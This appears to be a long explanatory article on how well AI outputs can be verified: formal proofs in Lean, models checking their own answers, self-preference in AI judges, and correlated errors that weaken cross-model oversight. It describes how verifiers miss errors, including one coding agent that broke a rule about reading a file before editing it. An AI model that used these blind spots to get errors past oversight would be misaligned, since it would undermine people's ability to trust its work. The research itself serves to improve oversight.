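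But a certificate shows only that the answer is correct for the problem the program received. Kong and colleagues describe a system in which a network reads the digits from a picture of a Sudoku puzzle and a solver fills in the grid. If the network reads a 1 as a 7, the solver may return a correct solution to a different puzzle. The researchers acknowledge this and treat a model that translates into logic as part of the generator, whose output a fixed program still checks. This works for Sudoku, where people wrote the rules. In the refund example, a model also wrote the rule, so the program enforced the model's mistake. Amazon's service also passes every approved answer through a solver, and it still approved 10 wrong statements.

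### Valid but misleading

Even with a perfect translation, an answer can follow from the facts and still mislead a reader. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, start from the premise that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs "for either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because an "or" statement is true if either part is. But readers will think that other countries may be affected, which the premise doesn't support.

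The same problem could arise if the chatbot told a customer who was already entitled to a refund, "If you buy our travel insurance, you will get a refund." In standard logic this follows, because the customer gets the refund either way, but most people would conclude that they have to buy the insurance to get it.

Chan and colleagues propose having a model list what readers would probably infer from a claim and a logic program test each inference. The more inferences fail, the lower the claim's score. They have not tested this method, and it might penalise harmless claims. For example, people who read that a central bank may raise interest rates also infer that it may not. Chan and colleagues call this inference acceptable, but it does not follow logically, so it would lower the claim's score. The method would also depend on a model's guess about readers, which no logic program can check.

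Their objection only slightly weakens the case for checking Sudoku grids or timetables, because people use these for their contents, not for what the wording implies. It matters much more for Amazon's service, which checks sentences that customers will read.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and it came with no paper that people could read, as *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*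 (Torres, 2026) notes.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly that statement.
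4. Several independent programs checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Software could do everything except vet the formal statement. No program can check that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because that meaning is not written in Lean. The comparison was fairly easy in this case because the statement belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had also described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

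A small slip can change what a formal statement means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so people would notice the mistake.

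The more dangerous mistake is to state something too weak. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A valid proof can also prove less than readers assume. Buzzard reports in a post on Xena that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

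Some statements are also too long for a quick reading. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library that AI wrote. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

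## How well does a model catch its own mistakes?

Most outputs have no formal statement to prove or answer key to match. The easiest way to check them is self-verification, which means showing a model its own answer and asking whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a chatbot says that the afternoon train leaves at 14:10 and then approves its own answer, although the train now leaves at 14:25. The model may never have learned the new time. It may be able to recall 14:25, but seeing 14:10 in the prompt pulls it towards that time, an effect called anchoring. Or it may rate 14:10 more highly because it wrote that answer, which researchers call self-preference.

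The approval looks the same in each case, but changing one thing at a time can help tell the causes apart:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Present the same error as someone else's | The model still misses it |
| Anchoring | Hide the answer and have the model solve the problem again | The error disappears |
| Self-preference | Replace the answer with another model's wrong answer, without naming either author | The model accepts the other model's error less often |

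### The same error, attributed to someone else

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models with the same error in two places. Tsui either inserted the error into the model's own reply and let the model continue writing, or put it in the user's message. Some errors were trivial, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, while others came from longer solutions that language models had written.

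Let $p_m$ be the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply, and $p_u$ the share after the same error in the user's message. Tsui's score is

$$1 - \frac{p_m}{p_u}$$

Tsui defines a model's "self-correction blind spot" as the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message, but from only 28 of 100 in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The term "blind spot" more often means a kind of error that a given verifier accepts nearly every time.

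Fourteen open models that answer without extended reasoning had an average score of 64.5%. Missing knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the same models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the score by 89.3%.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In four common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections cut its score by 76.0%. The gap was small or reversed in reasoning models, so this failure may matter less for current models.

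The 64.5% is also weak evidence of how often models miss errors in ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to catch those, but the experiment cannot show whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Besides, a verifier usually runs in a new conversation, with the answer in the user's message, so it already has the advantage that Tsui's test measures.

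### Hiding the answer

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this more usual arrangement with questions about medical images. It tested six small open models: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal, MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Each model answered questions from five datasets. In a new conversation, the same model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

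When checking their own answers to questions about medical images, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Counting the correct answers they rejected as well, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong, which is only slightly better than random guessing. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the models accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones. Medical images seem to be especially hard, since false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on a sample of questions about everyday images.

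When the models solved the problem again without seeing their wrong answers, they repeated the same error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a separate count of 1,503 wrong answers, solving again corrected only 125 (8.3%). Anchoring, in which the visible answer misleads the verifier, therefore explains few of these failures, and the models apparently misread the image the same way both times.

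Anchoring matters more in some other settings. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) finds that numbers in a prompt shift seven models' answers towards those numbers, and that longer reasoning does not reduce the effect. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), telling models to verify a suggested answer made them choose it 17.4 percentage points less often, but also made them more sensitive to wording. Stating the suggestion as a fact made models choose it 20.5 points more often without the instruction and 40.2 points more often with it. A developer who asks a model to check an answer should avoid wording that implies the answer is right.

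### Does a model favour its own work?

To test for self-preference, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written each one. This gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. They then used a statistical model to adjust for differences in how readily each verifier accepts answers in general and how convincing each generator's errors are.

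After this adjustment, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 (Lingshu) to 8.53 (MedGemma) times as high. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

A model can miss its own mistakes without recognising the answers as its own. It gave an answer because that answer seemed most probable, so the answer will probably seem convincing on a second look. Jin and colleagues compared models' verdicts on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the models accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones. A general preference for their own outputs would account for the 10.5 points but not for the other 7.1. That extra effect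 varied widely, from 26 points for Gemma to below zero for two of the six models.

Many studies of self-preference use a different test, in which a model compares its own answer with another model's and picks the one it judges better. The model may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so researchers look at cases where its answer is worse. Even then, a model that can't tell which answer is right may pick its own about half the time by guessing, which looks like bias.

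In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for guessing. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from a different model and measured how often the judge preferred it. On a test of following instructions, for example, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own inferior replies a 37.6% chance of winning and other models' inferior replies a 32.7% chance, so only 4.9 percentage points were specific to its own work.

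Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction, though some models still showed a clear bias. The result suggests that earlier studies often mistook a judge's uncertainty for bias toward its own answers. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

More recent work still finds some self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when the judge correctly identified an output as its own, so judges may recognize their own style even without a name. Neither result rules out that a judge favors its answer because it evaluates the content the same way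 it did when writing it.

### Testing one visible difference

Since looking at the whole problem again tends to repeat the error, Jin and colleagues designed a repair, MirageCheck, that asks a narrower question. Suppose a model looks at an X-ray, says that the broken bone in the forearm is the radius, and accepts its own answer. MirageCheck then takes four steps, each with the same model in a new conversation:

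1. The model answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer. Suppose it now says the ulna.
2. It sees both answers, but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them. For example, is the break on the thumb side or the little-finger side?
3. It sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
4. It sees only that observation and the two answers, in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports.

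The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it. The second answer helps decide what to look for but does not count as a vote against the original.

Jin and colleagues compared this with several other methods. The averages below cover all six models and five datasets, and the false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
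|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-verification | 73% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Solve again with the answer hidden, then compare | 90% | 5% | 52.6% |
| Describe the image before seeing the answer | 59% | 26% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 61.2% |

(The comparison puts plain self-verification at 73%, slightly above the paper's headline figure of 71.0%.)

MirageCheck cut the false acceptance rate by 19 points compared with the best alternative, although the paper's abstract gives a reduction of 14.6 points. Part of the reduction came from rejecting more of both correct and incorrect answers, since the false rejection rate also rose. Balanced accuracy improved by 3.5 points to 61.2%, not far above the 50% that random verdicts would score. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, balanced accuracy fell slightly.

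MirageCheck prevented self-verification from lowering accuracy. When the models revised their answers over five rounds using their own verdicts without MirageCheck, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck's verdicts, it ended at 41.3%. When a verifier wrongly approves an answer, the model gets no signal to change it, and without MirageCheck the models corrected at most 5.9% of their initially wrong answers on any dataset.

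### When the model can run tests

Better models do not necessarily gain more from checking their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models that solved more problems also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Having models check their own answers improved results less than having them check other models' answers.

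One study suggests that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. It found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the errors left for a second check are mostly ones the model has already missed.

A model that can act on a computer can also check its solution by running it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten terminal agents, which are models that carry out tasks by typing commands. In one example, an agent has to write a script that waits until a database is ready before starting a web service.

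The researchers used other models to find when each agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated the agent's work from that point in a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official tests to find out whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

| What happened after the first complete solution | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| The agent checked its solution | 99.5% |
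| When the check reported an error, the solution was wrong | 92.7% |
| When the solution was wrong, the check found an error | 61.4% |
| When the check passed, the solution was correct | 51.5% |
| When the check correctly found an error, the agent repaired it | 49.4% |

These agents nearly always check their work, and their error reports are usually right, but they miss almost four in ten wrong solutions. A passed check is weak evidence that a solution is correct, partly because so few first solutions were correct (about three in ten, judging by the averages).

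Checking still helped. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first complete solution and the final one. The agents differed most in how often they fixed the errors they found, with rates from 24% to 76%.

Agents can learn to catch their own mistakes better. Luo and colleagues had three Qwen3.5 models write first solutions, then had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, take over to check and repair them. Training each Qwen model on GLM-5.2's part of the work raised its success rate by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training on solutions written entirely by GLM-5.2 helped less, presumably because they did not show how to recover from the Qwen models' typical mistakes.

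### Errors of omission

Some errors, such as omissions, are harder to find because no particular statement in the text is wrong. If a chatbot tells a traveller to take the 14:10 train and then says to board at 14:25, a verifier can catch the error by comparing the two times. But if the chatbot leaves out that the traveller must change trains, there may be no false sentence for the verifier to flag.

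In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect different kinds of error in explanations of moral judgments about pictures. They took explanations with no known errors and planted one error in each. An omission left out a necessary step, a contradiction made the explanation inconsistent, and a hallucination added an invented detail. The models were not checking their own work, so the results show which kinds of error are hard to detect regardless of who made them.

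| Planted error | Found by six models | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30–68% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 70–94% | 69% |
| Hallucination | 50–88% | 66% |

The six models in the paper's current version include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating the check did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with five attempts at each explanation, the verifier found every contradiction every time but missed 58% of the omissions on all five attempts.

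The verifier found more omissions when it was told what to look for. It found 31% when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, and it raised false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it found 90% but raised false alarms on 50% of the sound explanations.

What counts as an omission is also debatable. Park and colleagues note that some readers may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention. But omissions are probably common, since they were the most frequent type of error in explanations that the six models wrote themselves.

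### When the same model can check usefully

Most of these tests give the verifier little that the generator did not have, which is the strongest reason not to dismiss self-verification. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriHarness* that a model can find its own errors if it gets new evidence, rival answers to compare or a narrower task.

Researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each of about 1,300 office and programming tasks ten times. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, they compared Opus's ten attempts claim by claim. When all ten agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Repeated sampling cannot reveal consistent errors like these. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

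VeriHarness therefore splits the checking into two jobs, which the same model does in separate conversations with access to the source files. In one, the model looks for evidence to settle disagreements between the attempts. In the other, it looks for errors that all ten attempts share, including requirements they all overlooked. In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three give the amount in dollars. In the first conversation, the model settles the disagreement by checking which report is newer. In the second, it checks the source and finds that the currency should be euros.

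In a third conversation, the model reviews the evidence, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, and every method used the same ten attempts.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Choose the attempt most like the others | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| The model reads all ten and chooses | 47.3 | 50.6 |
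| The model can also use the files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness chooses | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness chooses and corrects | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

When the model only reread the attempts, scores rose by at most a point. Giving it access to the evidence helped more, and telling it how to use that evidence helped more still. Part of the improvement came from 18 short, human-written guides on what to check in each kind of document. Without them, Opus scored 53.8 instead of 56.1.

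Models graded some of the benchmarks, and Opus itself graded one of them, so self-preference might have affected those scores. But scores also rose by 4.9 and 4.2 points on SpreadsheetBench 2, which compares each finished workbook with a reference cell by cell. Choosing an attempt cost \$1.44 per task with Flash and \$3.92 with Opus, on top of the cost of the ten attempts, and correcting it cost about three times as much as choosing.

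Errors shared by every attempt remained the hardest to fix. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, using VeriHarness to choose among ten attempts raised Opus's score by 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 when they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the cases where the model looked for a shared error and missed it, the model had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step.

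Zhang and colleagues also let Opus write its own guides after studying failures on practice tasks. In two experiments, these guides included a warning against treating a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier attempts.

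## Does a different model catch what the first one missed?

If a chatbot gives the wrong time, 14:10, and then approves it because it never learned the new timetable, a second model that did learn it can catch the error. So checking one model with another should help most when the two know different things.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 open models as checkers on nine sets of problems. The models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family (a Llama checking a smaller Llama's, for example), and answers from other families. The paper measures the benefit as "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 90% of all answers are correct and 96.6% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 6.6 percentage points.

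For recent reasoning models such as Qwen3, the gain from checking was largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. Training models to reason widened the difference. After this training, the Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but were better at checking other families' answers.

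Models from different families can still be similar, so the researchers also measured how similar their written solutions were. Across 108 pairs from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled the generator's. Choosing a verifier from a different family therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

### Why separately built models make the same mistakes

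Models built by two companies that had no contact can still make the same errors. Both companies probably train on much of the same public text, including any web pages with outdated facts, such as an old departure time. They also build and train their models in similar ways, which may lead the models to draw the same wrong conclusion from the same text.

Developers also often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and the new model can pick up the stronger model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got an exam question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions. The agreement suggests a common origin, but Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the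 two models.

A badly worded question may mislead every model in the same way, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. They also suggest that a different architecture may not be enough to make models err differently.

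### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, mostly using published results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
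| Same wrong answer when both err, on average | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 97.5% | 100% |

The random level is one third on HELM because each question has three wrong options. It is lower on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options.

Random choice underestimates how often models would agree by chance, though, because exam writers include wrong options that look plausible. Suppose 60% of the models that err choose one wrong option and 20% choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently will then agree 44% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2$), not 33%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this. So part of the gap between 33% and 60% may come from the questions.

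Some pairs of models agree more than others on the same exam, which plausible options cannot explain. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture, with other features held equal. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, with more accurate models making more similar errors. The paper's regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average models.

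To see what this means for checking, suppose that the verifier answers each question itself and accepts the generator's answer if the two match. It accepts a wrong answer only if it also errs and also picks the same wrong option:

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = P(\text{verifier errs} \mid \text{generator errs}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both err})$$

If the verifier errs on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 60% of that half, it will accept 30% of the generator's wrong answers. The 60% agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate how many errors a second model would miss.

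Kim and colleagues used this kind of verifier to estimate other models' accuracy. It overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

They also tested a task that wasn't multiple choice, in which 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions. People rated 450 of the same résumés paired with job descriptions. For two models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common, because an odd human rating makes both models appear to deviate in the same direction.

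### A similarity measure that allows for chance

Two accurate models will agree often just because they are both usually right. Goel and colleagues designed a measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), that removes this effect. It compares the agreement observed between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

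For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The researchers average this over all questions to get $c_{\text{obs}}$. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $n$ options, the expected agreement is

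$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10. They therefore agree on 76 questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.76. Independent models would agree on about 65, so CAPA is $(0.76 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.31$. If the two models had chosen different wrong options on all 10, CAPA would be 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, so it is 0.38 in both cases.

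Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions in their own words, and nine judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, and the researchers used those answers to measure accuracy and calculate CAPA.

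Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B). If Qwen2.5 7B was no more accurate when answering in its own words than on multiple choice, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Even with accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. The score counts all accepted answers, right or wrong, so the result does not show how much of the favouritism came from accepting more wrong answers and how much from rejecting fewer correct ones.

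The researchers then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, because these might be alike through distillation or because one was a further-trained version of the other. Models in the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, so their mistakes were more alike even after the adjustment for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

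This agrees with the finding by Kim and colleagues, but the confirmation is only partly independent because both teams used results from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Both papers date from the first half of 2025, so they cannot show whether the trend has continued. If it has, the leading models of late 2026 will share a larger part of their remaining errors.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect

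A verifier can also miss an error it would never have made itself, because the wrong answer is well argued. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that they tended to accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators, sometimes much larger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B.

The two generators might have failed on different problems, so Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are also made by the same company, so some of the jump to 83% may reflect similarity instead of strength. But nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subject areas, so similarity within one family cannot fully explain the jump.

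To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or elementary mathematics, and missing final answers. These obvious faults became rarer as generators became stronger. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, a strong model might overlook one case early in a problem and then reason correctly from there, so a verifier that reads the solution line by line finds nothing wrong.

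Verifiers that were better at solving mathematics problems were also better at checking answers to problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, however, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, no matter how good the verifier was at mathematics. This is partly because verifiers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. When verifiers rejected correct answers to the hardest problems, they had made a mistake in their own reasoning 39.1% of the time.

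Checking tends to help weaker generators more. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter answers to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B before filtering and 2.5 points less accurate afterwards. With strong generators, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference, because both missed most of the errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that stronger models are better at checking other families' answers. This is compatible with the rise from 32% to 83%, which concerns the strength of the generator rather than the verifier. When both models improve, the two effects work against each other, and neither study shows which is larger.

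### An experiment with two reviews

Most people who paste one chatbot's answer into another use recent commercial models, not the open models in these studies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a setup closer to theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the work in new conversations, and a program matched the problems they reported to the planted errors.

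In the main comparison, Opus and GPT-5.4 saw only the finished work, not the request that led to it. One review by Opus found 56 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 different ones.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus and Opus | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The difference is 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0. But GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, so this does not show that using two different models caused the difference. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, using the 29 pieces of work for which no review had failed. The two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors (52.4%), and the mixed pair found 82 (56.6%). That gap of about 4 points could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.1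 to 10.3, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one.

The two reviewers also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, we would expect about 54 of the 150 errors to be missed by both, but 65 were. Multiplying their separate miss rates would therefore be too optimistic. The overlap does not prove that the models share a particular weakness, because some errors were probably hard for any reviewer to find.

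Song checked the records of all 900 review sessions and excluded one run of 30 self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. Song also excluded 14 cross-model reviews that had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output. The excluded self-reviews were not part of the main comparison, but the remaining Opus records have no raw output either, so Song treats those records as unverified.

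Other details probably matter more for the 14-point gap. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have missed some of the errors that Opus found. The number of errors found also varied greatly between runs, with Opus finding 56, 37 and 29 in its three runs. The 14-point gap compares the highest figure for each kind of pair. Across all runs, pairs of Opus reviews found 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors, and mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7%.

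Song also repeated the analysis on an older public dataset of errors by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, with Claude 3 Opus as the second model. The mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. This doesn't support the main result, but the models and the task were too different for it to be evidence against that result.

A different model is not automatically a better reviewer. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. Opus averaged 28.6%, while the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% or 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request. The best reviewer also varied with the material. Opus scored highest on code, with 40.7% to GPT-5.4's 37.2%. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Opus 24.5%.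 Song used only ten pieces of work of each type and did not test these differences for significance.

A second model can also add false alarms. Of the 1,995 complaints by other models that matched no planted error, 136 seem to have flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A verifier with older training data than the generator could reject the new departure time, 14:25, for the same reason.

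Opus planted the errors deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how well it finds its accidental mistakes. The same-model reviewer also had little information to work with. Zhang and colleagues note that even a reviewer with the same tools as the generator can find evidence that the generator missed, by looking up or recalculating one specific claim. Giving the first model the timetable might help more than asking a second model that doesn't have it.

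### Verifiers that err in opposite directions

Two equally accurate verifiers may make different kinds of mistake. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on rubrics, which are lists of specific requirements for a piece of work. For each of 2,458 human-labelled items, a model read a research report or the record of a coding agent's work and decided whether it met one requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was best on the coding records, with 89.4%.

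The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. The researchers conclude that these failures depend more on the individual model than on how hard the requirement is.

Differences in strictness probably account for some of this. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini and Opus sometimes overlooked missing steps. In one case, Gemini accepted an agent that had broken a rule to read a file before editing it, apparently because the agent had just created the file. Strict verifiers err mostly by rejecting work that meets the requirement, and lenient ones by accepting work that does not. These two kinds of error cannot occur on the same item, so the verifiers' errors will overlap little even if they share many false acceptances.

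The overlap is also higher than it looks. Peng and colleagues do not state their formula, but overlap is usually the number of items both models get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If they used that formula and both models err equally often, an overlap of 16.1% means that each model shares about 28% of its errors with the other, and 20.6% means about 34%. Judging by their balanced accuracy, these models err on roughly 7% of report items and 13% of coding items. If their errors were independent, the overlaps would be only about 4% and 7%.

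### Why the overlap figures differ

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both err, they agree 60% of the time, while the rubric study found overlaps of 16% to 21%. Tan and colleagues found 9.6% for self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model gives every time. The studies differ in what they count, the denominators they use and the tasks they gave the models.

| Study | What counts as shared | Divided by | Task |
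|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 60% | Both models choose the same wrong option | Questions that both get wrong | Multiple choice with four options |
| Peng and colleagues, 16.1% and 20.6% | Both verifiers give the wrong verdict | Probably, items that at least one gets wrong | Yes-or-no verdicts on long documents |
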